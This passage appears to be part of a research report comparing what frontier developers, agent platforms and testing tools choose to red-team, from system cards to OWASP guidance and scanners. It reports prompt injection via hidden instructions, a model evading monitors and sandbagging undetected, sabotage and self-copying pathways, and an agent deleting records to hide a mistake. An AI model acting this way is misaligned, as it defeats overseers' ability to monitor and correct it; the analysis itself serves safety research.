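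*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the same people with and without a list. Eleven industry practitioners attacked a model for ten minutes unaided, then ten minutes with fixed risk categories and attack styles, then about thirty minutes with personas. The personas were short descriptions of imagined users, from which software generated attacks. The practitioners treated the categories as inspiration, and one wished they had been available from the start. All were surprised by some of the attacks generated from their own personas. This suggests that a list can widen a search when testers are free to depart from it. But everyone worked in the same order, so practice may account for part of the benefit. Deng and colleagues call for a larger controlled experiment.

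The practitioners' reactions are also a reason for caution about simulations. Several held back when writing as themselves and went further when writing as an invented character. An AI attacker may not respond to that difference in the same way.

Deng and colleagues also ran automated tests on six models, and the results show why a high success rate can be a poor guide to breadth. A "historical revisionist" persona raised average success from 15.3% to 25.7% but made the prompts slightly less varied in wording. Automatically generated personas of ordinary users produced the most varied prompts, with a success rate of only 16.0%. A team that chose its persona by success rate alone would pick the revisionist and lose some variety in wording, though that is not the same as variety in harms.

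### The missing experiment

A direct test for deployers could use the retailer's customer-service agent. Researchers would give every tester the same access and eight hours, and randomly assign each tester one of three briefs. The first would list the retailer's concerns, such as leaks, offensive replies and promises the retailer can't keep. The second would list harms by how much damage they could do to everyone, including help with weapons, destructive actions by the agent and unequal refunds. The third would contain no list. The briefs should be about the same length, and the two lists should use examples and definitions in the same way, because these features could also affect the results.

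The researchers would plant faults in the agent beforehand so that they knew what each group had missed. Harmless stand-ins could replace real weapons advice. Testers would also need thousands of past conversations, or software to run new ones in batches. Otherwise every group would probably miss the unequal refunds, and the brief would appear to have no effect on the kind of harm where an effect matters most.

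Judges who did not know which brief had led to each finding would then remove duplicates. One panel would score each finding for its likely cost to the retailer, and another would score its total harm to the public. The choice of judges matters, because in the exercise run by Weidinger and colleagues, members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, while outsiders judged that it had in 41%.

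Such a study would have to be larger than most. If 40% of testers with the public-harm brief found a serious public harm, compared with 20% of those with the business brief, researchers would need about 80 testers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) had 20 participants in all. Three groups of 80 would total 240 testers, only slightly more than the 225 in the Weidinger and colleagues study.

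Studying red teaming at AI developers would require a separate version of the experiment, with a frontier model, more time and testers who understand biology, chemistry or autonomous AI behaviour. Results from a shop's chatbot would provide little evidence about how such specialists respond to a brief. Researchers would need interviews, rather than either version of the experiment, to find out who writes the briefs inside companies.

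A fourth group could test whether limited time is what causes business tests to displace others. Its testers would get both lists and sixteen hours. If they found as much public harm as the group with eight hours and only the public-harm list, the displacement would occur only when a company refused to pay for the extra time.

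## What frontier developers' system cards and safety frameworks test

A retailer that leaves weapons tests to its model's developer can look up at least part of what the developer did. Frontier developers usually publish a system card with a major model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. The largest also have a frontier safety framework, a written policy on which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards give far more space to AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, and to help for people who want to cause mass harm, than to offensive replies, leaks and wrong advice. We would expect the reverse if fear of lawsuits and bad press drove testing at these companies.

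### Where the pages go

The cards are long enough to show a company's emphasis. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on LessWrong, a system card that Anthropic published in June 2026 ran to 319 pages. The contents list in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is detailed enough to count pages by kind of harm. The figures below are the differences between the starting pages of consecutive parts, so they are accurate to about a page. They cover the 64 pages of tests before page 71, where OpenAI turns to the severe risks in its framework.

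Anthropic's newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. The figures for this card are rougher because they count only the 23 numbered subsections that *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) comments on. Mowshowitz reviews each new card on a blog and concentrates on what has changed, so the count can omit even a long set of tests if they are familiar.

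Outside organisations ran some of the tests. Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra's alignment, meaning whether it does what its operators intend. AISI also tested Mythos 5.2, as did METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, mentions in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it had also assessed GPT-6 Astra.

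| Kind of harm | GPT-6 Astra: pages, out of 64 | Mythos 5.2: subsections, out of 23 | Outside testers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and content | 6 (disallowed content, users under 18, images) | 0, though chapter 4 covers harmlessness | None |
| Liability and privacy | 5 (prompt injection, health answers, false statements) | 1 (prompt injection) | Gray Swan (OpenAI) |
| Misuse uplift | 2 (attempts to get round refusals), with more from page 71 | 1 (biology), plus chapter 3 on cybersecurity | SecureBio (OpenAI) |
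| Autonomy | 51 (alignment and monitoring) | 20 (alignment and AI research) | AISI (both), Apollo Research (OpenAI), METR (Anthropic) |
| Societal | 0 | 1 (malicious influence campaigns) | None |

Autonomy takes up 80% of the pages counted for OpenAI. Another reader might classify some pages differently, because OpenAI's content tests include hateful images and its tests for teenagers cover emotional reliance on the model, which could become a societal harm if millions of teenagers developed it. Moving all six content pages to the societal row would still leave autonomy with 51 pages. The societal row probably understates Anthropic's work, since the company's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair of models also covers bias and users' wellbeing.

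OpenAI's alignment tests check, among other things, whether the model respects warnings, whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken, and whether it declines to exploit a planted weakness. OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on monitoring tests, which measure whether someone who reads a model's written reasoning could tell that it was misbehaving. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. A company that tested only to protect its image would have little reason to look for this ability, and even less reason to publish what it found.

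OpenAI's newer *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) moves severe risks from the back to the front. Biological capabilities alone take up pages 7 to 22 (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). In one exploratory test, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it has to invent methods for computational biology. Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. The GPT-5 tests listed in Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) relied more on questions about attack planning, virology and laboratory troubleshooting. So OpenAI has kept adding harder biological tests, including some that its framework's thresholds don't depend on.

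Google spreads its reporting over many shorter documents. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* is an index of what the company calls "simple, structured overviews", with 16 Gemini cards dated 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon. A card can be short on detail because it relies on an earlier one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for training data, hardware, software and Google's commitment to operate sustainably, which is where a reader would look for environmental impact.

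Outside testers can partly make up for differences in what companies publish. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* applies its own benchmarks to new models and has reports on 78 of them. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%.

Gray Swan divides its work into nine areas, four of which it calls catastrophic: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The five general areas are security, data protection, harmful content, bias, and interaction between people and AI. The spread is more even than on OpenAI's pages, and bias has its own area. But none of the nine covers job losses or environmental damage, perhaps because nobody can measure either by attacking a model.

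### How the frameworks choose their risks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* rates that family of models High for the first two and below High for self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In November, EconoTimes reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for self-improvement (*OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026).

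GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities crossed a threshold in OpenAI's framework that required safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypted the model's files, monitored every task in which the model used tools, and paused internal work that did not yet comply.

The April 2025 version of the framework set the criteria for adding a risk to the list. The capability had to have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defined as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI had to be able to measure the capability. The harm had to be new, meaning that people could not already cause it without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

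That definition does not include OpenAI's own losses. It is a threat model for public harm, but its threshold is very high and can exclude large harms as well as small ones. In the earlier invented example, unequal treatment of customers cost the public $10 million at one retailer. The same problem at 20,000 retailers would cost $200 billion, which is large enough to count as severe. But the harm would build up slowly and the retailers could repay their customers, so it would probably fail the last condition. It might also fail the measurement condition, since OpenAI does not see the retailers' refund records.

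Most societal risks have the same difficulty. The measurement condition also makes the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described part of a written rule, because a harm that testers can't score doesn't qualify, however large it is. OpenAI had a practical reason for the condition, since a threshold can't trigger anything if nobody can measure whether it has been crossed.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework is similar. Its September 2025 version set critical capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and models that might undermine human control. Harmful manipulation comes closest to a societal risk, but Google included it because it could cause severe harm at scale.

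Applying the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) takes much judgement. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, the company had to decide whether the model had reached its second threshold for chemical and biological risk. Teams worked with the model on two scenarios, including one about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overestimated how new its ideas were.

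Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what result would have changed the decision, and complained that such assessments are "a function of vibes". He disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold for automated AI research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

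Developers can still test for harms outside their frameworks. OpenAI's content rules cover self-harm, violence, sexual material and much else, and its tests for users under 18 have six categories of their own. OpenAI builds many of these tests from real conversations in which its existing models did not respond well enough. This is a sensible way to find known failures, but it is likely to miss rare attacks that haven't happened yet and harms that no single conversation reveals, such as unequal refunds across customers.

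### Anthropic's threat model for autonomy risk

In its risk reports, Anthropic assesses the danger from all its systems together, including unreleased ones. The second report came out on 14 August 2026 and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It includes an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release.

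*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, identifies three threat models in Anthropic's risk report: misalignment in high-stakes settings, risks from automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts four, apparently because it treats known and novel weapons separately. Anthropic works out the misalignment threat model in the most formal detail. That model covers only the most catastrophic outcomes, so it would exclude an agent that deleted a retailer's order records to hide a mistake.

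Anthropic then lists eight possible pathways from misalignment to catastrophe, which the LessWrong post groups into pairs. In examples from Anthropic's earlier sabotage reports, a model might do safety research badly on purpose, plant a hidden weakness in its successors, or run copies of itself without permission. For any of these to end in disaster, the model would need a reason to act, the ability to succeed, and a way to avoid detection for long enough, so evidence against any one of the three lowers the risk.

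Anthropic's earlier *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the kinds of evidence the company uses. It starts with expectations based on how people use the model and how previous models behaved. It then covers the monitoring of training, including an exercise in which red teamers tried to defeat that monitoring. Anthropic also assesses whether the model can reason without leaving readable traces, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. The update also addresses the risk that training has made the tests unreliable, since a model that has learned to pass a test may behave differently elsewhere.

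In August Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is, it kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before. Models now do so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests that the results can no longer show how much more the models can do.

Outsiders have checked parts of this work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February risk report, draws on five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

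The August report disclosed a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that block a model from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web reported that they did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months, and as a result it changed its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons to a worse one. Biological weapons had been near the top of its threat model throughout. Ranking a risk highly makes a company more likely to build safeguards, but someone also has to test whether they are switched on everywhere.

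### Who chooses the areas for outside red teamers

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2024) explains that OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test, because they know the early results and what the model may be able to do. They consider where they expect new capabilities, which areas have caused content-policy problems before, the relevant context, and how people will use the system. Outside experts can then add areas or make them more specific.

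For each area, OpenAI wanted a starting hypothesis about who or what might cause which harm, and to whom. The paper's examples include natural sciences, cybersecurity, violence and self-harm, and bias. The bias questions cover decisions on hiring, education and credit, which are similar to the retailer's unequal refunds. Priorities depended on the product. For GPT-4, they were natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour, while for the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias.

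None of the four considerations mentions lawsuits or reputation. Business concerns could still enter through the second one, if complaints and press coverage shaped the content policies. Ahmad and colleagues also distinguish open exploration, where red teamers may test what they like, from structured testing, where OpenAI names the areas and threat models in advance. Outsiders have much more influence over open exploration.

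Since then, developers have automated more of the attacking. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The fixed set of attacks in the GPT-6 Astra card covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, and half of them come from an attacker whose attacks OpenAI did not use in training. The model's success rate at resisting hidden instructions from third parties rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. An automated attacker can search an area far more widely than a person can, but people still have to choose the areas and decide what counts as a success.

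The outside testers in the recent cards are mostly specialist organisations. A developer that invites a biosecurity group has already decided what the group will look for, so the choice of organisation partly replaces a brief. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that Microsoft's red team examined GPT-5 for content safety and psychosocial harms as well as frontier risks, while the US and UK government institutes concentrated on cyber, biological and chemical risks. None of the GPT-6 Astra testers identified in the table specialises in employment or discrimination.

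These specialists do not get much more testing time than they used to. Outside testers of GPT-5 had continuous access for at most two to three weeks. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report 18 days later, four days before the release. SecureBio's findings still led OpenAI to change the model. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused such requests throughout.

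### How far the cards count against crowding out

OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards show that business harms have not simply displaced catastrophic ones in testing. The cards report extensive testing for catastrophic misuse, as the economic argument predicted for large developers. The amount of work on autonomy is harder to reconcile with that argument, because Weil expected companies to neglect such research when their rivals would share the benefits.

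One explanation is that autonomy tests also protect the business. OpenAI's workplace tests cover misbehaviour such as unauthorised transactions and data loss, which would drive customers away. A retailer whose agent wiped its order records would complain to the model's developer whether or not anyone called it a safety problem. Some of the 51 pages would therefore also belong in a business-impact threat model. Testing whether models evade monitors or deliberately fail evaluations has a less obvious commercial use, although a developer that runs the same models on its own systems could suffer serious losses if it can't supervise them.

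Page counts are also a poor measure of effort. Software can produce many pages of alignment results overnight, while a trial with teams of biologists takes far longer and may fill only a few pages. A developer could spend thousands of hours protecting its brand and leave nearly all of that work out of the card. The frameworks determine which severe risks a company must account for, so a card written to show compliance will discuss those risks at length, however the company divides its staff and budget.

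Companies also decide what to withhold. Anthropic redacted an entire appendix of its earlier risk report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August report because it contains a good deal that Anthropic "did not have to disclose", but only if the company had not left out the worst. Both companies' documents include embarrassing material, so they are probably not purely public relations, but we can infer little from this about how many hours went into each kind of test.

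The evidence is stronger on societal risk. OpenAI's written criteria would exclude most slow, repairable or unmeasurable harm even if the company faced no threat of lawsuits, so the omission can be explained without crowding out. Neither the criteria nor the page counts can show whether work on catastrophic risks also took staff away from societal ones.

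## What deployers and their testing tools look for

Few companies that use AI but don't build it publish anything like a system card, so the evidence about their testing is indirect. It comes mainly from what the makers of business agents disclose and from the harms listed in guides and tools that a company like the retailer could use.

### What the makers of agents disclose

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded what the public could learn about 30 prominent AI agents at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat assistants that can use tools, five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and thirteen were enterprise platforms for automating business tasks. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, including eight about safety, evaluation and social impact. Across all 30 agents, they found no information for 135 of these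 240 safety entries. The missing share was 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. For 25 of the 30 agents, the maker disclosed no results from its own safety tests.

An agent's developer may matter more than its type. Anthropic's Claude Code, which the researchers counted as a chat agent, was the only one with information in all eight entries. Manus, another chat agent, had information in just one.

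The companies also meant different things by safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published system cards on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse, and these cards applied to seven of the 30 agents. Enterprise platforms mostly treated safety as compliance and data security. Ten agents had no documented safety framework, but only five had no documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 (an outside audit of how a service company protects its customers' data). We would expect this pattern from the economic argument, since a business choosing a platform will ask first what happens to its own data.

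An empty entry means only that the researchers found nothing public. A platform may test thoroughly and show the results to customers under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, and it covers the firms that sell agents more than the firms that buy them. An ordinary retailer that buys an agent probably publishes even less than the firm that sells it.

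### HubSpot's agents

A platform can sit between the developer and the retailer. For example, HubSpot, which sells software for marketing, sales and customer records, lets customers build Breeze agents by filling in templates, and its software automatically selects one of OpenAI's models to run them. HubSpot and the business that configures the agent are therefore both deployers.

Staufer and colleagues found that people have close control over a HubSpot Breeze agent while designing it but can have almost none afterwards. An agent can start work when a record changes and finish without anyone watching. HubSpot requires human approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. The researchers found no documented way to stop an agent partway through a task.

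HubSpot's published safety information is mostly compliance certificates and data protection material. The company uses a protective layer called PurpleLlama and had an outside firm try to break into the product, but it didn't publish the test's method or results. Tool permissions and user roles limit what the agent can do more than content filters do, and the business customer sets up much of this.

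Breeze agents work mainly on a company's internal databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox that limits the effect on the outside world. That is a fair reason to worry less about catastrophe, but the sandbox does less to protect the retailer's customers, whose orders and refunds are in those databases.

Enterprise platforms also generally left it to the business using the agent to tell people they were dealing with an AI, and that business may have no commercial reason to do so. Twenty-one of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing this by default.

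### Guides that leave the harms to the client

The best-known free guidance for companies that want to test their agents comes from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the places where an attacker could get in, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

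The planning phase provides the step that Sinha and colleagues found missing from papers on AI red teaming. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described a draft that went out for public comment in July. In that draft, teams set objectives and rules of engagement at the start. After a successful attack, they measure what data it exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it was. They then report to executives, engineers and compliance staff. A team following this procedure can test for weapons advice or unfair refunds, but only if someone makes that an objective.

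Other OWASP guidance leaves that decision to the organisation being tested. OWASP's *AI security testing* tells testers to match their objectives to the organisation's requirements, compliance duties and risk management. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, the page for the project behind the manual, lists security vulnerabilities, bias and user trust as its concerns. Only bias is clearly a societal risk, and catastrophic risk is not on the list.

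The difference can be easy to miss because "alignment" has more than one meaning. In the tests of GPT-6 Astra, it meant that the model does what its operators intend. In an earlier red-teaming guide, OWASP (2025) listed alignment as one of five threats, but used the word to mean that a system's output fits the organisation's values. Under that definition, a retailer could truthfully report that it had tested alignment after checking only that its agent is polite and never recommends a rival.

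Promptfoo, which sells red-teaming software, suggests "Starting at the Business Level" by consulting stakeholders, writing a code of conduct, and identifying legal concerns and brand risks. This is sales material, so it is evidence of how a vendor presents red teaming to customers, not of what those customers test.

### Three test menus

The choice of harms is more concrete in testing software, because a customer who changes no settings gets the default tests. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent sends hostile prompts to a model or agent and scores the replies. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes a free tool with more than 190 probes, each a set of prompts designed to cause one type of failure. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes a garak-based service for companies that run models on their own systems.

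| Kind of harm | Microsoft | garak (examples) | Red Hat (defaults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and content | Hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content | Slurs and toxic text | Hate speech, sexual content, violence, self-harm |
| Liability and privacy | Leaks of personal data, copyrighted text, insecure code | Leaks of training data and hidden instructions | None, but customers can add their own |
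| Misuse uplift | No separate category | Malware, with other malicious uses off by default | Malware, fraud, illegal activity |
| Autonomy | Forbidden or irreversible actions, departures from the task | Attacks on agents | None |
| Societal | Unfair treatment of groups | Misinformation | Misinformation |

The rows are approximate. Self-harm is much more than a brand problem, and some of the malware and fraud that Red Hat tests for would not count as serious harm.

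Microsoft's tests cover several of the retailer's worries well. A scan for prohibited actions checks whether an agent takes irreversible steps, such as deleting files, without telling the user and getting confirmation. This behaviour is close to that of the agent that deletes order records to hide its mistake. Under Microsoft's default list, financial transactions also need human approval, and social scoring is forbidden altogether. When Microsoft (2025) introduced these tests in November 2025, it described data leaks, prohibited and high-risk actions, failure to stick to the task and hidden instructions as "the most pressing agentic risks".

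The set of tests Microsoft sells to customers has no category for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The "violent content" category includes descriptions of weapons, so a scan might catch some requests, but it is not designed to test whether an answer would work. There is also no test for deception, or for a model that deliberately underperforms. Microsoft knows about these risks, since its own red team examined GPT-5 for frontier risks as well as content safety, but the tests it sells are narrower than those it applies to a frontier model.

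Garak's omissions are partly due to how it ranks its probes, which fall into four tiers. According to garak's documentation, a probe ranks higher if it reveals a security risk, if the conditions that make a weakness dangerous are common, or if it tests resistance to hostile prompts. One set of probes uses Do-Not-Answer, a collection of questions that models should refuse. In NVIDIA's reference list, the probes in this set for malicious uses and hazardous information are in the lowest tier and outside the default scan.

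Business priorities may have little to do with that. garak also puts Do-Not-Answer's probe for hate and toxicity in the lowest tier, although a brand-conscious company would want to find hate speech. A tester also learns little from a fixed list of blunt questions when a modern model refuses nearly all of them. Whatever the reason, a company that runs garak with its default settings will not ask those questions.

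Some commercial testing tools cover catastrophic misuse involving mass-casualty weapons. Akka's *Hazard reference* uses the published AILuminate taxonomy, which has a category for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The testing company Giskard sells a probe that tries to manipulate an agent into "discussing or promoting" the development, production or distribution of such weapons.

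A reply can fail Giskard's probe without giving an attacker anything useful. If the retailer's AI agent praises nerve agents, it embarrasses the retailer but doesn't make the public less safe. A scanner could give that reply the same score as a dangerous one that explains the step a would-be poisoner was missing, since telling them apart takes a chemist's expertise. So a test labeled catastrophic may still mostly measure harm to the brand.

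None of the three menus in the table is well suited to finding unequal refunds. Microsoft's definition of unfairness includes treating social groups inequitably, but its scan scores one exchange at a time. As documented in late 2025, its tests for leaks and prohibited actions covered only single messages in English, so they would have missed customers who write in a second language. Red Hat's tool comes closer because it varies its prompts by demographic group, region and writing style. But it counts how often the model complies with harmful requests, grouped by type of harm and method of attack. A retailer would have to rebuild the test to compare how well the agent serves different customers.

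### Brand tests as an addition

In January 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks added a reputation category to its red-teaming product. Its *Enhanced AI Red Teaming with Brand Reputation Risk Detection* lists four threats: endorsements of competitors, content that tarnishes the brand, discriminating claims and political endorsements. Three of these matter mainly to the company deploying the AI, but discriminating claims can also harm the people they describe.

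This threat model is almost entirely about business impact, and Palo Alto Networks presents it as filling "a critical gap in AI security". It isn't evidence of displacement, though, because the company added the new category to three existing ones (security, safety and compliance), and the announcement doesn't mention removing any tests.

Red Hat's product shows why software can often avoid the trade-off. In its example of a customised test, a fictional bank adds five categories to the eight defaults: executive pay, renegotiating debts, investment advice, reports of suspicious activity, and money laundering. Only money laundering is plainly a crime against the public. A customer who asks a chatbot to reduce a mortgage payment is doing nothing wrong, but the bank doesn't want the chatbot to agree to it.

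By default, the tool makes 30 copies of each category's description and varies them to produce prompts. The eight standard categories therefore start with 240 copies, and the bank's five add 150. This lowers the standard categories' share of the test from 100% to about 62%, but the amount of testing for public harm stays the same, so the smaller share alone doesn't show crowding out.

The limit is more likely to be staff time for dealing with the results. If a bank has two engineers and a week before launch, fixing the chatbot's remarks about executive pay could delay work on fraud. Whether this happens depends on how companies handle their findings, which can't be learned from a product page.

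Customised tests also give the deployer more control over the threat model. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes an experimental system that separates the method of an attack from the behaviour the attacker wants. A tester can use one method, such as asking the model to play a grandmother, to seek hate speech, stolen software keys or anything else on a list. Which behaviours are acceptable depends on the deployment's context. If the tester names no behaviours, the scan uses the whole safety branch of the list, so the default test is broader than one limited to a few chosen behaviours.

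### Microsoft's threat-model scheme

Microsoft's AI red team describes each threat in five parts, using its own scheme, which it published in January 2025 after testing more than 100 generative AI products. The system is the whole model or application under test. The actor is the person the testers imitate, who may be hostile, like a scammer, or an ordinary user. Tactics and techniques are the stages and methods of the attack, which the team matches to public catalogues of hacking methods where it can. The weakness is the flaw that lets the attack succeed, and the impact is the result.

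For the retailer, the system might be the customer-service agent with access to orders. The actor is a dishonest customer who hides an instruction in the delivery notes. The weakness is that the agent treats the notes as a command, and the impact is a refund the retailer doesn't owe. If the actor is instead a poisoner and the impact is a usable recipe for poison, the same five parts describe misuse uplift.

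A team can use the scheme to describe a dangerous capability, but the scheme doesn't require anyone to look for one. It also doesn't rank impacts or record who bears them. A team could describe only threats to a company's revenue, or only threats to the public, and still be using the scheme correctly.

Autonomy risk fits less well, because the actor is always a person. Including ordinary users helps, because a shopper could innocently ask the agent to correct an order and the agent could delete the record. But when a model hides its abilities from its testers, there may be no outside user to imitate. The red team listed how to probe for persuasion, deception and self-replication as an open question. It also thought language models judged hate speech more reliably than chemical, biological and nuclear content, for which it wanted specialists. This is the measurement problem that Holmstrom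 and Milgrom described, and it may help explain why Microsoft's automated product covers hate speech but not nerve agents.

### What neither side may test

A retailer that rents a frontier model and doesn't modify it has a good case for leaving weapons tests to the developer. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. They point out that this could make evaluation easier, because evaluators can focus on a handful of models. Companies would gain little from each hiring chemists to run much the same tests on the same three model families.

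The case is weaker for a company that downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can copy and run. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, addresses a team that has just launched an internal chatbot built on such a model and wants to test it on hardware it already owns. The developer cannot monitor how that team uses the model, and any filters on the developer's own service don't come with the download. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests about biology, also note that the priority given to safety varies across models. A deployer that relies on the developer therefore needs to check how much care that developer takes.

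Even a well-tested model can become dangerous once a retailer connects it to tools that pay refunds or delete records. If the retailer can turn each of ten tools on or off, there are 1,024 combinations, and the model's developer cannot know which the retailer will choose. Staufer and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to design valid tests of an agent using the model alone, without information about the deployment.

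The documented part of this gap is about disclosure and control. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card for the agent itself rather than the underlying model, and all four are made by frontier developers: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described guardrails that customers could set up but did not describe a sandbox to contain failures. Staufer and colleagues describe an enterprise agent as the joint product of a platform provider that cannot foresee every use and a business that cannot inspect the model.

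The claim that the resulting combinations go untested is an inference, because HubSpot or its customers may test them privately, and the retailer's engineers may try out the refund tool for weeks before launch. Nobody appears to have asked a sample of developers, platforms and deployers for their test records on the same products, which would show how much none of them tests. Staufer and colleagues are more confident about the risk of false assurance, in which buyers and regulators draw conclusions about an agent from documents about a model.

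Testing tools can also leave gaps. At the end of 2025, Microsoft's red teaming agent could test calls to Azure tools by agents on its own Foundry platform. It did not support agents on other platforms, browser automation, computer control or calls to functions the customer had written. If the retailer's engineers had written their own refund function, the scan would have missed the part of the agent that moves money. Microsoft's sample code for agents turns on tests for prohibited actions, task adherence and data leaks. Microsoft calls its list of prohibited actions illustrative, asks customers to review it and leaves them responsible for compliance.

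Fine-tuning, or further training on a company's own examples, also undermines the division of labour, because it changes the model. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes a rented model on 50,000 past conversations so that it sounds more like the retailer's staff. The developer's test results on weapons advice apply only to the model before that training. The fine-tuned model may refuse such requests just as reliably, but someone has to test it again to find out.

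Microsoft recommends a scan when a company creates a fine-tuned model. The scan checks for hate speech, self-harm and insecure code, among other things, but has no category for weapons uplift. A retailer that followed this advice could find that its model had become more likely to produce hate speech, but probably not that it had become more willing to help someone poison people. To check for that, the retailer would need to ask the developer to repeat its own tests on the fine-tuned model, or buy a scan that includes weapons and have a specialist read the failures.

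## Counts of evaluations, benchmarks, research papers and incidents

Companies rarely publish a full list of the tests they run, so researchers have counted what is public: the reports that come with new models, the questions in popular benchmarks, research papers, written warnings about models, and harms reported in the news. Four studies from 2025 that used such counts show that developers publish little about most societal harms. The studies also found almost no testing for catastrophic risks, mainly because they left out the documents that describe it.

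Results on commercial harms are harder to reconcile. Most risk-related questions in the benchmarks that developers cite test for false or unreliable answers, which any business would want to prevent. But the leading AI companies have published hardly any research on copyright, even though AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits by early 2025.

### Seven social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them studies and leaderboards by outsiders. It scored the detail on each of seven subjects from 0 to 3. Leaving a subject out scored 0, a vague assurance that the developer checks for a problem scored 1, a result with little explanation scored 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret it scored 3. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

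Some of that gap comes from the sampling. A developer's report scored 0 on every subject it omitted, whereas an outside study entered the sample because it had evaluated one of the subjects. For example, half the developers' reports had nothing on sensitive content. The other half averaged about 1.8 on it, judging by the quarterly scores that Reuel and colleagues published, so excluding the zeros narrows the gap but does not close it.

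| Subject | Developers' reports with nothing on it | Outside assessments |
|---|---|---|
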